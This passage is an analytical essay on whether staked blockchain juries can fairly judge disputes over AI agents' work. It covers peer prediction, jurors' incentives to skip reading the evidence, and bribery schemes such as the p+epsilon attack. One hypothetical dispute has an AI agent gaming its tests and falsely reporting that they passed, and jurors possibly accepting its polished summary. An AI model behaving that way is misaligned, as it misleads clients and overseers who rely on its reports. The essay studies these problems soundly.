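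In case B, jurors may vote for the popular reading of the mandate instead of the correct one. The agent lost 30 percent of the client's money in a weekend, which many people will take as proof that the risk was not moderate. A juror who trades for a living might conclude that the mandate allowed every trade. If she expects each of the other two jurors, independently, to side with the client with probability 0.7, a vote for the operator loses her 53 dollars on average, while a vote for the client gains her 29. Voting honestly therefore leaves her 82 dollars worse off on average than voting for the client. Even if she thinks she could change the other jurors' minds, she has no way to discuss the case with them. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, a thread on an Ethereum research forum, raises an early objection that the system could reward groupthink in subtle cases. Even everyday words can cause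 this kind of trouble. Schuh mentions that UMA's voters could not agree in 2025 on what counted as a suit.

"Moderate risk" is also a matter of degree, and paying jurors to agree can shift where they draw the line. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies graders who see quality on a continuous scale but can only report "high" or "low", and who earn a reward for matching another grader. If the average quality is 0 and the organiser asks for "high" above 0.1, a grader who sees 0.11 should report "high". But she thinks there is only a 48 percent chance that her peer also saw something above 0.1, so she reports "low". If other graders near the line do the same, the effective line moves up to perhaps 0.13, and graders just above that have the same reason to report "low". The line keeps rising until everyone reports "low" regardless of what they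 see.

In this model, the line stays in place only if it is exactly at the average, and any small error makes it drift again. A stable line can exist if the work falls into two clearly separate groups, such as pages that load in one second and pages that take nine. So payment for agreement is most dependable when the cases are easy to tell apart. In a pool that judges many trading mandates, the meaning of "moderate" could drift until jurors always side with the client or always with the operator.

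Without an agreed standard for deception, jurors in case C may share only their expectations about AI. For example, each may expect the others to think that AI systems lie. Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller call answers "phony focal points" when they attract votes because voters believe a prejudice or mistake is widespread. A juror can vote for such an answer without sharing the prejudice. Frongillo and colleagues give a mild example, in which a grader reads a well-written essay with many em-dashes and becomes a little less sure that other graders will mark it highly, because those graders may suspect that an AI wrote it.

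Jurors could also be prejudiced in the agent's favour, since people who stake tokens in a blockchain court may be unusually fond of software and inclined to excuse any misbehaviour as a bug. With either prejudice, the verdict would depend on how jurors expect each other to vote and hardly at all on what the agent did.

### Paying for information instead of agreement

Peer prediction rules are payment rules designed to make honest reports profitable when nobody can check the answer. The simplest pays for a report if it matches a peer's, which resembles a court's payment for coherent votes. More elaborate rules pay according to how well a report helps predict a peer's. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a 2005 method by Miller and colleagues makes honesty an equilibrium in which anyone who deviates alone does worse. The method requires a common prior, meaning that before anyone sees the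 evidence, all participants hold the same beliefs about how likely each answer is and how the evidence relates to it.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, also asks people to forecast each other's answers. Frongillo and colleagues describe a later version that can work with three jurors. Each juror submits a vote and a forecast of how many jurors will side with the operator. To pay the first juror, the program raises the second juror's forecast by a fixed step if the first juror voted for the operator, or lowers it by the same step if she voted for the client. It then pays her according to how well the adjusted forecast predicts the third juror's vote, plus a separate amount for the accuracy of her own forecast.

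The professional trader in case B would do better under this rule. She thinks the third juror has a 30 percent chance of siding with the operator. Suppose she expects the second juror, who knows less about trading, to forecast 20 percent, and the step is 10 points. Her vote for the operator would raise the forecast to 30 percent, which matches her own estimate, and a vote for the client would lower it to 10. She therefore makes more by voting for the operator, even though she expects the client to win. The panel may still rule for the client by two to one, but the court records her dissent and doesn't fine her for it.

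Other methods compare answers across several tasks. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 method, a juror earns 1 if her vote matches a peer's on the same case and loses 1 if her vote matches the peer's on an unrelated case. If everybody always votes for a refund, the reward and penalty cancel out. If half of all cases deserve a refund and honest jurors agree on the same case 80 percent of the time, an honest juror earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average.

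This comparison needs other cases of the same kind, which a one-off dispute doesn't supply. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) has the same problem with environmental sensors, because a single physical site offers only one task. A court that repeatedly decides whether entries belong on a list might have enough similar cases. But disputes about a website contract, a trading mandate and alleged deception have too little in common for jurors' votes on one to show how often they would agree by chance on another.

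Even with enough cases, the court might not get the standard it wants. Frongillo and colleagues find that when quality follows a bell curve, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule prevents the drift towards unanimous answers but pushes the dividing line to the middle of the curve, so half of all work counts as unsatisfactory, whatever the contracts require. They suggest asking for three or four grades and converting them into two afterwards, which lets the organiser choose between a few dividing lines. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) rewards people for ranking items in the same order as a peer, and proves that honest ranking earns the most under a broad class of models. This method needs several items to rank. A jury might be able to compare a disputed website with a few reference sites, but it would still have to decide how good a site must be to count as satisfactory.

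The truth serum can work with a single case, but it relies on the common prior, and strangers from around the world may start with very different beliefs about AI or trading. It is also harder to explain to a juror than "vote with the majority". Honesty is often one of several equilibria, and *Theorist Toolbox* notes that equilibria in which reports carry no information can pay at least as well.

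Most of the guarantees assume that a juror cares only about the average payment. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, look for rules under which honesty gives a better spread of payments for anyone who prefers more money to less, including people who hate losing money. They found that no existing rule naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and they designed one that does when each juror's evidence points to either yes or no. None of these rules removes a juror's private interest in who wins, although *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) describes work from 2021 that adds side payments between participants to offset it. Under any of these rules, the juror also has to read the file first, and the calculations above leave out that effort. *Outsourcing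 Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) takes it as its main problem.

### Whether courts of law do the same

Defenders of staked juries can reply that courts of law also reward predictability. Judges don't like being overturned, and lawyers advise their clients by forecasting what a judge will do. Lesaege and colleagues compare their system's appeals to those in United States federal courts. Under the policy of Kleros's General Court, appeal jurors who lack the skills for a case should uphold the earlier ruling unless they see signs of an attack. In a response to a critic, Kleros points out that members of ordinary juries often leave the hard thinking to others.

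Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller think that jurors in a staked court resemble arbitrators only superficially. An arbitrator may be able to guess what colleagues will decide, but must still find the best-justified answer, argue about it and give reasons. A juror can do the whole job by guessing how the other jurors will vote. They conclude that these courts' rulings are not arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce under a 1958 convention. Kleros maintains that its process can fit within legally binding arbitration. If Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller are right, a client who wins against an operator may be unable to collect more than the money already in escrow or posted as a bond.

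The requirement to give reasons is probably the more important difference. A judge who expects a reversal is forecasting what a higher court will find justified, and must publish an argument that others can attack. Kleros courts can require jurors to justify their votes, but Lesaege and colleagues concede that a program can't easily tell a real justification from a random string of characters. They propose a special court where other jurors would rule on violations of this requirement, and those jurors would also be paid for agreeing with each other.

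Predictable rulings have some value for oversight, even when the convention behind them is crude. If operators know that juries treat a 30 percent loss in a weekend as a breach of "moderate risk", they can trade more cautiously or write a more exact mandate. In case C, a jury that convicts because it expects AI systems to lie is just as predictable, but the operator can't avoid a conviction by supervising its agent better.

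## Why jurors may not study the evidence

Reading the evidence takes time, and the court cannot see whether a juror has done it.

### Rational ignorance

Rational ignorance means leaving information unread because it is not worth the effort of getting it. In the classic account, which concerns voters, Downs (1957) argues that a rational person looks for information only if the expected return outweighs what they spend to get it, which is mostly time (*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*). For a voter, the return is the benefit of having the better party in power, multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the election. If the better party is worth 10,000 dollars to a voter and the chance is one in a million, a perfectly informed vote is worth one cent.

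Downs concludes that most citizens do best to rely on information they come across anyway, in conversation or in a newspaper at the barber's. Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each voter gets that benefit whether or not he has read anything, so each leaves the work to others.

A paid juror usually doesn't care who wins, so it makes no difference to her that a single vote on a jury of three often decides the case. She cares about her pay, which depends on her vote whether or not it is decisive. A court can therefore pay her for a good vote, which nobody does for Downs's voter. It has to, because jurors on a flat fee would do best to toss a coin, as Schwartzbach points out. But a staked jury pays jurors for agreeing with each other, and a juror may be able to predict the other votes without reading the evidence.

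*Uneven outcome distribution possibly providing economic incentive for bad actors*, a thread on the Kleros forum, gives the example of a juror who notices that 90 percent of disputes about a register of verified humans end in rejection, and writes a program that always votes to reject. Jurors with large stakes have the strongest reason to do this, because the court draws them for more cases than they can read.

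According to a reply in the thread, Kleros tries to deter automatic voting by setting deposits so high that it loses money on average, based on how often each outcome has won in that court. If a juror who votes without reading the evidence matches the ruling 90 percent of the time, the slash has to exceed nine times the fee. At 98 percent, it has to exceed forty-nine times the fee. The reply also warns that once automatic voting is profitable, jurors can start choosing the usual outcome because they expect others to do so, which makes that outcome even more predictable.

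The defence has limits in courts where nearly all cases end the same way. *KIP-63 Parameter Updates due to High Gas*, a proposal on the same forum, says that the court for the human register would need extremely high deposits to make it unprofitable for jurors to always vote to reject. It instead proposes parameters that give this strategy an "acceptably low return".

### How much effort a payment buys

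Schwartzbach and Ioannis Caragiannis model the problem in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*. A juror first chooses how much effort to spend on the case, with effort measured in the same units as her pay. The effort gives her a signal, an impression of which side is right, and she then votes with it or against it. The majority decides the case, and her payment depends only on what share of the jurors voted as she did. Jurors don't talk to each other, but they can compare past rulings with their own opinion of those cases.

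If a juror makes no effort, her signal is no better than a coin toss. More effort brings the signal closer to the truth for well-informed jurors, but takes it further away for misinformed ones. A misinformed juror might, for example, trust fluent explanations and become more convinced by an agent's false account the more of it she reads. Jurors don't know which type they are, because the court never learns the truth.

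Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that under any payment rule of this kind, it is an equilibrium for every juror to make no effort. If all the other jurors toss coins, both votes are equally likely to match the majority, so studying the file doesn't raise a juror's expected payment. Raising the reward doesn't remove this equilibrium.

They also prove that every equilibrium that tends towards the truth has a mirror image that tends equally strongly towards error, in which each juror spends the same effort and then votes the opposite way. The payments stay the same because the program cannot check which answer is true and pays according to how many votes agree. A juror could learn to behave this way from past rulings. If a court has repeatedly accepted agents' false reports, a careful juror will find that her own reading of the evidence predicts the losing side, and she will earn more by voting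 against it.

A further result describes when effort begins. Let Q be the extra pay that a juror can expect from voting for the true answer instead of the false one. Suppose that a well-informed juror who spends effort x is right with probability

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x)/2.

A little more effort raises her accuracy by e^(−x)/2 per unit, and her expected pay by Q × e^(−x)/2. She keeps working as long as this increase in pay is more than 1, the cost of a unit of effort. At the start, when x is zero, the increase is Q/2, so if Q is 2 or less, she makes no effort to read the evidence. If Q is larger, she stops at x = ln(Q/2), where her accuracy is 1 − 1/Q.

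| Pay gap Q | Effort | Accuracy | Gain over a coin toss, after paying for the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 90% | 2.39 |
| 20 | 2.30 | 95% | 6.70 |

The gap the court needs rises steeply at high levels of accuracy. It is 4 for jurors who are right 75% of the time and 20 for jurors who are right 95% of the time.

The gap also depends on the other jurors, because voting for the truth pays only if they tend to vote for it too. In Schuh's three-seat panel, a juror's vote makes a difference to her pay only when the other two agree with each other. The difference, G, is then the fee plus the slash. If each of the other two is right with probability a, independently, then

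Q = G × (a² − (1 − a)²) = G × (2a − 1).

When all three work equally hard, a must also equal 1 − 1/Q, which gives

G = 1 / ((1 − a)(2a − 1)).

The smallest G that satisfies this is 8, at an accuracy of 75 percent. For any smaller G, the only equilibrium is that no juror reads the evidence. An accuracy of 90 percent requires a G of 12.5, and jurors reach it only if their initial accuracy is above 60 percent. If they start below that, each juror earns more by making less effort, and they end up voting at random.

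In case A, the disputed 2,000 USDC website, an hour of a web developer's reading costs 60 dollars at a dollar a minute. If that hour makes a juror 90 percent accurate, one unit of effort costs about 37 dollars. Schuh's fee of 5 and slash of 200 give a G of 205 dollars, or 5.5 units. That is below the minimum of 8, so jurors who reason this way and expect no appeal will not read the file at all. To sustain 90 percent accuracy, the fee and slash would have to total about 466 dollars.

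### Simulated juries

Good and bad equilibria both exist, so Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated 100 jurors over 50 rounds to see which ones jurors would reach. In an opening round, every juror spent one unit of effort, enough for a well-informed juror to be right 82 percent of the time, and voted according to her signal. In each later round, the jurors saw how the others had just voted and chose the effort and vote that would pay best against those votes.

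When jurors in the majority earned a fixed reward and the rest earned nothing, verdicts were mostly random for rewards up to about 2.5. Above that level, they abruptly came to depend on how well informed the jurors were. Verdicts were nearly always correct if most jurors were well informed, nearly always wrong if most were misinformed, and still random if the two groups were about equal in size. A payment rule similar to Kleros's, in which the majority shares a reward and the minority shares a loss of the same size, produced the same abrupt change when the total reward reached about 60.

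The verdicts also depended on how much effort jurors made at the start. A reward of 3 is enough to sustain effort, but verdicts were still mostly random when jurors began with very little effort. If the members of a new pool start by guessing, they may therefore never begin to read the evidence, even if the pay is enough to keep them reading once they have started.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also tried to save money by calculating the smallest payments that would make a chosen level of accuracy an equilibrium. With payments designed for 75 percent accuracy, the simulated court did well at first and then drifted towards random verdicts. Jurors on the winning side of a close vote earned little more than those on the losing side, so a close vote reduced jurors' effort and made the next vote closer still. Generous payments would avoid this, but the court's designers would have to know roughly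 how effort affects accuracy for real jurors. The researchers concede that this may be hard to estimate.

### Agreement without reading

The model underestimates how well jurors can do without studying the evidence. It treats a vote cast without reading the evidence as a coin toss, but real files contain cues that a juror can pick up in seconds. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays. A student can see the length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. These may have little to do with quality, but all graders see the same ones, so they can agree with each other almost perfectly without reading any essays.

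Gao and colleagues prove that no general payment rule based only on graders' reports can guarantee that every grader earns the most by reading honestly. The program that calculates the rewards receives only the reports, so it cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about grammar. Their result covers both simple payment for matching votes and the more elaborate peer prediction rules.

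In case A, jurors might go by whether the site opens at all, or by which party wrote the tidier statement. In case C, where the client accuses an agent of gaming its tests and lying about the results, the agent's own summary is the easiest thing to read. If all three jurors rely on it, each earns 5 dollars for a minute's work, and the court accepts the report that the client says is false. An operator who understood this would have a reason to put more effort into the summary than into the software.

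### What it costs to read an agent's log

Research on failed AI agents can be used to check the reading times assumed for the three disputes. Several teams have paid or recruited people to read agents' logs and find the mistake that caused the failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three experts annotate 289 logs from systems in which several agents work together. Each expert needed about 31 minutes per log in a set that averaged 33 steps, and about 14 minutes per log in a set that averaged 8. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent a total of 84 hours on similar work. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, they had to visit the same sites to see whether the information had been there.

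Logs of serious software work are much longer. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, and the software repair runs averaged 287 steps and about 450,000 characters. That is around 75,000 words, or five hours of reading at 250 words a minute. At the experts' pace in the study by In and colleagues, 287 steps would take between four and a half and eight and a half hours. A reasonable estimate for case C is therefore one working day to read the log and a second to rerun the model and check its reports.

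Skimming the end of a log is a poor substitute for reading all of it. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, half of the decisive errors came at least 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the totals for two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one. A juror who read only the end would see a plan that appeared to have been checked.

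Careful readers also disagree, which reduces what a juror can earn by reading. Zhang and colleagues had computer science students annotate logs. Two students reading the same log named the same agent as responsible 66 percent of the time and the same step 40 percent of the time. Without opening the log, a student could have matched the final label in 40 percent of cases by always naming the agent most often responsible in that type of task. Judging from these percentages, which come from different comparisons, a day's reading may improve a juror's chance of agreeing with other jurors by much less than she would hope. Choosing between a refund and a payment should be easier than finding one step among hundreds, so jurors would probably agree more often than these students did.

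*Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a proposal conceived for Kleros, assumes that reviewing a case takes work and that honest jurors sometimes reach the wrong answer. George advises anyone setting up a court to estimate how often careful jurors will match the consensus and how often jurors who make no effort will guess it.

With those two estimates, one can calculate the lowest fee that pays for reading. Let c be a careful juror's chance of matching the ruling, g a guesser's chance, and k the cost of reading. The careful juror must at least break even, so c × fee − (1 − c) × slash has to be k or more. The guesser must not profit, so g × fee − (1 − g) × slash has to be zero or less. Together these give

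fee ≥ k × (1 − g)/(c − g).

The table assumes that careful jurors match the ruling 95 percent of the time, and it leaves out any share of other jurors' stakes.

| Guesser's chance of matching | Fee for an hour's reading ($60) | Fee for a day's reading ($480) | Fee for two days' work ($960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $67 | $533 | $1,067 |
| 75% | $75 | $600 | $1,200 |
| 90% | $120 | $960 | $1,920 |

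Schuh's fee of 5 dollars is far below all of these. A large slash can't make up for a small fee, because the slashed money only moves from one juror to another. Three jurors who each spend 60 dollars' worth of time and share 15 dollars in fees lose 165 dollars in total, however the court divides the money. Careful people would leave such a pool, and the jurors who remained would mostly be those who guess.

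Kleros pays jurors more than the fee in Schuh's example. *KIP-69 Parameter Updates (April 2024)* proposed fees between 0.01 and 0.062 ether per juror, or about 30 to 190 dollars at that month's prices. *KIP-63 Parameter Updates due to High Gas* puts the effort in the court for technical disputes at 80 euros per task. Fees like these could pay for the work in case A, but would not pay for a day spent reading an agent's log.

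### What might make jurors read

The most direct remedy is to pay jurors more. In case A, with guessers who are right three times in four, three jurors at 75 dollars each cost 225 dollars, or 11 percent of the price of the website. That seems tolerable, but the same panel would use up 45 percent of the sum in a 500-dollar dispute. For case C, the panel would cost 3,600 dollars, nearly twice the price of the website. To deter guessing, the court would also have to slash 3,600 dollars for each wrong vote, more than three times Schuh's minimum stake. Fees could vary with the cost of checking each question, but someone would have to estimate that cost before anyone had read the file.

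Specialist pools reduce the effort of studying the evidence, since a web developer can find in an hour something that a person outside the field might miss in a day. Experience may also improve agreement. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) had each spent at least a year building and debugging systems of agents. Before they discussed the logs, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But In and colleagues recruited experts with between five and more than ten years of experience, and 56 percent of the steps marked as mistakes were marked by only one of the three. Some of these disagreements were about strategy, such as whether an agent should have searched the web before writing code, and more expertise would probably not settle those.

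A credential can keep unqualified people out of a specialist pool. Schuh lets a pool check each juror's credential when she joins and again when the court seats her, so a revoked licence takes effect at once. The pool's quality depends on the organisation that issues the credentials, and if that organisation stops working, the pool slowly empties. The blockchain company Nethermind, in *Mechanism for curation of jurors*, sees problems with relying on credentials directly and proposes a web of trust instead. Both methods assess what a juror is able to do, but an expert who earns 5 dollars a case has as much reason as anyone else not to read the file, and her knowledge of the field may even make her better at guessing. By contrast, In and colleagues interviewed their experts, tested them on sample logs and paid them professional rates whether or not they agreed with each other.

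Planted cases with known answers address the problem more directly, because they reward a juror for being right whatever the other jurors do. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using occasional checks by a trusted evaluator. Both pay graders for agreeing with the evaluator when there is a check. When there isn't, one pays for agreement with other graders and the other pays a flat amount. The flat payment needs fewer checks for the same or stronger incentives, because nobody loses money by ignoring the easy cues that other graders follow. They report that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large university class. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), a later analysis, finds that the flat payment has this advantage only if lazy agreement pays better than honesty when nobody checks and honest grading takes no effort. It acknowledges that this possibility is a serious criticism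 of paying for agreement, because easy cues are common in practice.

Testing a staked jury with planted cases, whose answers are already known, would be expensive. Suppose that one case in ten is planted, that jurors can't tell which, and that an hour of reading raises a juror's accuracy from 75 to 95 percent. If the juror values that hour at 60 dollars, reading pays only if a wrong answer on a planted case costs at least 60/(0.1 × 0.2) = 3,000 dollars more than a right one. The planted cases also have to look real, and on a public blockchain anyone can check whether a dispute has money in escrow. Someone would have to lock up that money, pay the jurors and certify the answers, so the court would depend on the kind of trusted authority it was supposed to replace.

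A court can certify the correct answer to some questions about agents. For example, it could commission software that returns stored answers when tested, then see whether jurors notice. It would be much harder to produce a case in which everyone agrees that an agent deceived its client.

Shorter questions reduce the effort of reading to a level that a small fee can compensate. Voting theory gives some support for this. Martinelli's *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003) shows that a large electorate can choose well even if each voter learns almost nothing, as long as the first bit of information takes almost no effort to get. If even the first bit takes real effort, voters in a large enough electorate learn nothing and the result is no better than chance. This doesn't apply directly to jurors, who, unlike Martinelli's voters, don't care about the outcome. But the threshold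 in the jury model has the same source, since jurors ignore a file when even a first look takes more effort than the increase in their expected pay is worth.

In case A, the court could ask whether the page loads within two seconds, which a juror can test in a minute. In case C, it could ask whether the tests at step 140 failed and whether the agent reported that they passed. The parties would have to point jurors to the relevant evidence, and Downs warns that people who supply free information choose the facts that favour their side. Letting the opposing party answer reduces this problem, but an operator with the full log knows better where to point than a client who has seen only part of it. Short questions can also miss the dispute. A website can pass every test and still be useless, and two contradictory statements don't establish deception. Jurors might also give the whole log to an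 AI model, which would take little effort but make the court dependent on the model.

Some jurors may read the evidence without being paid to. Downs allows that people can enjoy being well informed. In *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury*, Lanni (2026) asks why Athenians turned up to serve on juries of 201 or 501, where one vote hardly mattered. Drawing on research on modern voters, she suggests several motives, including money, social pressure, a sense of duty and the satisfaction of expressing an opinion. Jurors who vote from home under a pseudonym feel little social pressure. A public record of their votes could give them a reputation to protect, but it would show how often they agreed with the majority, not whether they had read the evidence.

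A sense of duty could still help a new pool. If enough jurors start out conscientious and fees at least cover their time, they can set a standard that makes careful reading profitable for those who join later. If only a few read carefully while most guess from the obvious cue, the careful ones would lose 200 dollars whenever their reading contradicted that cue, and most would presumably leave.

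## Bribery and the p+epsilon attack

Jurors who vote for money are likely to be offered more by someone else. The losing side in a dispute has an obvious reason to bribe them, and the size of the bribe it needs depends on what the court pays.

### The price of one vote

Suppose that in case A the agent delivered an empty folder instead of the website. The honest ruling is a refund, but the operator wants the jurors to vote for release. Schuh calculates the price of a vote as the reward the juror gives up plus the stake she loses to slashing. A juror who is sure her two colleagues will vote for a refund expects to lose a 5-dollar fee and 200 dollars of stake if she votes for release, so her vote costs 205 dollars. The operator needs two votes, so a ruling worth 2,000 dollars costs 410.

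Doubt lowers the price. If each colleague, independently, votes for a refund with probability q, a vote for release costs the juror on average

205 × (2q − 1).

At 90 percent the bribe needed is 164 dollars, and at 50 percent it is zero. It also falls once another juror has taken a bribe. A juror who knows that the other two votes will split earns 107 dollars whichever side she joins, so a very small bribe is enough to change her vote.

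The prospect of an appeal, by contrast, raises the bribe needed to sway the juror. If she expects a larger panel to restore the refund, voting with her bribed colleague loses her 200 dollars and voting with the honest one earns her 107, so the bribe needed rises to 307 dollars.

A plain bribe is awkward to arrange. The operator has to wait until the court has drawn the jurors, and then the operator or juror who acts first risks being cheated by the other.

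### A promise that costs nothing if it works

In January 2015 Buterin published an attack that avoids most of these difficulties, and credited it to Andrew Miller. The attack targets Buterin's simple game, in which voters earn P for siding with the majority.

| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Others vote for the true answer | P | 0 |
| Others vote for the false answer | 0 | P |

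The briber now promises everyone who votes for the false answer a payment of P + ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small extra sum. He owes this money only if the true answer wins.

| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Others vote for the true answer | P | P + ε |
| Others vote for the false answer | 0 | P |

In both rows, the payoff is higher in the right-hand column. If all voters choose the higher payoff, the false answer wins and the briber owes them nothing. Even a voter who is certain the attack will fail earns more by supporting it, because the briber covers the loss if it fails. Voters do have to believe that he would pay, so he can lock the money in a smart contract or with an escrow provider they trust.

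Random selection of jurors protects much less against a publicly promised bribe than against a private deal, because a public promise can cover whoever the court draws.

In Schuh's court, the promised bribe must also cover the juror's slashed stake. The table shows one juror's result in dollars if the operator promises $206 to anyone who votes for release, payable only if the refund wins. It assumes that nobody appeals.

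| This juror | Other two both vote refund | Other two split | Other two both vote release |
|---|---|---|---|
| votes refund | +5 | +107 | −200 |
| votes release | +6 | +107 | +5 |

### Is the false vote really dominant?

Voting for the false answer is only weakly dominant, though Buterin called it a dominant strategy. The middle column, which his two-row table leaves out, covers the case where the other votes split and the juror's own vote decides the outcome. She then earns 107 dollars whichever way she votes. The promise adds nothing, because her vote for release makes release win.

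There is therefore a second equilibrium, in which two jurors vote for a refund and one for release. Neither of the two would gain by switching, and the third makes 6 dollars but would make only 5 by joining them. The client gets the refund and the operator pays 206 dollars for a failed attack. On a larger panel, a bare majority for the truth is also an equilibrium, provided the promised bribe is large enough that jurors in the minority would not gain by switching.

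The objection came up within days of Buterin's post. On the forum LessWrong, DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, described the game with 99 players, and a commenter called Woett pointed out that 50 votes against the attacker and 49 for him is also an equilibrium. In that version, every player loses one point if the attack succeeds. Each of the 50 earns 10 points by voting against him and would earn 9 by switching, so each has a reason not to switch. DanielVarga conceded that the false vote was not dominant in the textbook sense.

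Buterin replied in the same thread that he doubted such a delicate balance could last among many confused and imperfectly rational players. He preferred to assume that any one vote has no chance of deciding the outcome, in which case his claim holds.

That assumption suits a vote among thousands better than a jury of three, where a single vote often decides. But the balance is fragile on a small jury too. If each colleague votes for a refund with probability q, a vote for release earns

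q² + 205 × (1 − q)²

dollars more on average than a vote for a refund. This is positive whatever q is, so a juror who doesn't know which part her colleagues will play does better to side with the briber. The jurors would need some way of settling who holds out, such as a custom that the first two seats do. Even then, a holdout whose partner gives way loses 200 dollars.

It makes more difference if jurors care a little about the verdict. Suppose a juror expects each colleague to be 90 percent likely to vote honestly. Her vote decides the case 18 percent of the time, and she should vote honestly if a correct ruling is worth at least about 16 dollars to her. If she thinks each colleague is only 50 percent likely to vote honestly, a correct ruling has to be worth 103 dollars. She might therefore refuse the bribe in a pool with a good reputation but accept it elsewhere.

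### What the briber has to deposit

The briber pays only if the attack fails, but jurors will want evidence that the briber could pay. The attack fails only when a majority votes for the truth, so on a panel of N jurors whose vote is final, the briber owes at most (N − 1)/2 bribes.

The briber has to promise each juror more on a larger panel, because a court that divides the losers' stakes among the winners pays each winner more when the vote is close. On a panel of seven, a juror who makes the vote five to two for a refund earns 87 dollars, not 5, and a promise of 206 would not be enough to make her vote for release. The table gives the smallest whole-dollar promise that, under Schuh's terms, makes a vote for release pay more whenever the juror's own vote would not decide the case.

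| Panel | Bribes that can fall due | Promise per juror | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $206 | $206 |
| 7 | 3 | $288 | $864 |
| 15 | 7 | $342 | $2,394 |
| 31 | 15 | $374 | $5,610 |

An operator could therefore attack a three-seat panel with half the money that a plain bribe would cost, and expect to get it back.

Appeals can make this attack cost the operator more. If all three jurors voted for release and a later panel overruled them, the operator would owe all three. The promise would also have to be larger. A juror who expects a reversal can earn 415 dollars as the only honest vote on her panel, against 5 if she joins the others, so she would want more than 410 to vote for release. Three promises of 411 dollars come to 1,233, which is still less than the price of the website, but the operator would then have to deal with the next panel as well.

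### Defences

Paul Sztorc, who designed an early voting system of this kind called Truthcoin, proposed requiring large deposits from voters and taking more from the minority the closer the vote is, up to the whole deposit near an even split. Buterin accepts that the attack still works in principle, but the attacker must now promise more than the whole deposit, and he suggests that one might assume nobody with that much money will attack.

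This is not very reassuring for a small jury. If Schuh's court put the entire minimum stake of 1,000 dollars at risk, the operator in case A would have to promise at least 1,006 dollars instead of 206. Tying up that sum for four days at 5 percent a year costs about 55 cents in interest. Larger deposits raise the real cost of a plain bribe, because the briber has to pay it whether or not it works, but they also increase what jurors lose for honest disagreement.

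Another defence lets each round of voting decide who earned a reward in the previous round. An attacker would then have to corrupt every later round too, and because there is no last round, the deposit needed for the attack has no limit. Buterin found two flaws in this defence. First, if the attacker pays everyone in one distant round, whichever side wins, voters in each round before it will expect the next round to endorse the lie. Second, because money far in the future is worth less today, the deposit needed is very large but not unlimited, and ordinary deposits could achieve that more simply. Courts with appeals use a version of this defence with a fixed number of rounds. In Schuh's court, nobody can overrule the panel of 31, so jurors on that panel face the attack in its original form.

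Jurors could also try to take the briber's money without giving him the verdict. If each of Schuh's three jurors voted for a refund with probability two thirds, the panel would rule correctly 74 percent of the time. The average juror would make about 35 dollars, seven times the normal fee, because one of them would often collect the bribe. Buterin considered schemes of this kind and found that they break down. A juror who expects her colleagues to keep to the plan makes about 15 dollars more on average by always voting for release than by keeping to it herself. All the jurors can work this out, so they all vote for release and earn 5 dollars each.

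The client can answer a bribe with another bribe. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that one party's gain from a false ruling is usually another's loss, so somebody often has an equal reason to pay for a true one. In the resulting auction, the winner pays nothing and the loser may owe bribes to almost half the voters. This should discourage attackers who can't tell how rich their opponents are. The honest side also starts with an advantage, since some voters will vote honestly on principle or because they never hear about the offers.

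But rival bribes protect the side with more money to lock up, which may not be the side that is right. The post suggests that voters would choose at random, in proportion to the two bribes, but a voter is indifferent between the sides only when each side's chance of *winning* is proportional to its bribe minus the normal reward. If the normal reward is 5 dollars and the bribes are 305 and 205, the side with the larger bribe wins 60 percent of the time, whatever the evidence. An operator with hundreds of jobs can probably outbid a client who wanted one website.

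A reply to the post mentions a counterattack that needs no rich ally. It requires a court that allows appeals and divides a fixed total among the winning voters. Jurors may then find it worthwhile to force an appeal, hoping that the briber can't afford the next panel and will have to pay the current one. The reply compares the bidding war to the takeover fight between Mesa Petroleum and Unocal, in which one side made shareholders an offer resembling a p+epsilon attack and the other responded with a similar offer.

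Schuh relies on escalating appeals and on the idea that capturing the final panel would destroy the value of the tokens the attacker must hold. The second argument is less convincing against a briber than against someone who buys up the jury pool, because a briber doesn't have to hold any of the court's stake. In Schuh's design the stake can also be USDC, which would keep its value if the court collapsed.

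The remaining hope is that jurors are honest. Buterin observes that Bitcoin has the same weakness. An attacker could offer miners slightly more than their normal reward to work on a false version of the record, and pay them only if that version loses. Bitcoin has survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that attackers doubt they would succeed. He thinks voting schemes might survive for the same reason.

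The table gives a rough estimate of how honest a jury would need to be. It assumes that the operator in case A promises 206 dollars, that nobody appeals, and that each juror independently either refuses on principle or accepts.

| Jurors who refuse | Chance that release wins | Operator's average gain | Average bribe paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $1,000 | $77 |
| 70% | 22% | $432 | $91 |
| 90% | 2.8% | $56 | $50 |
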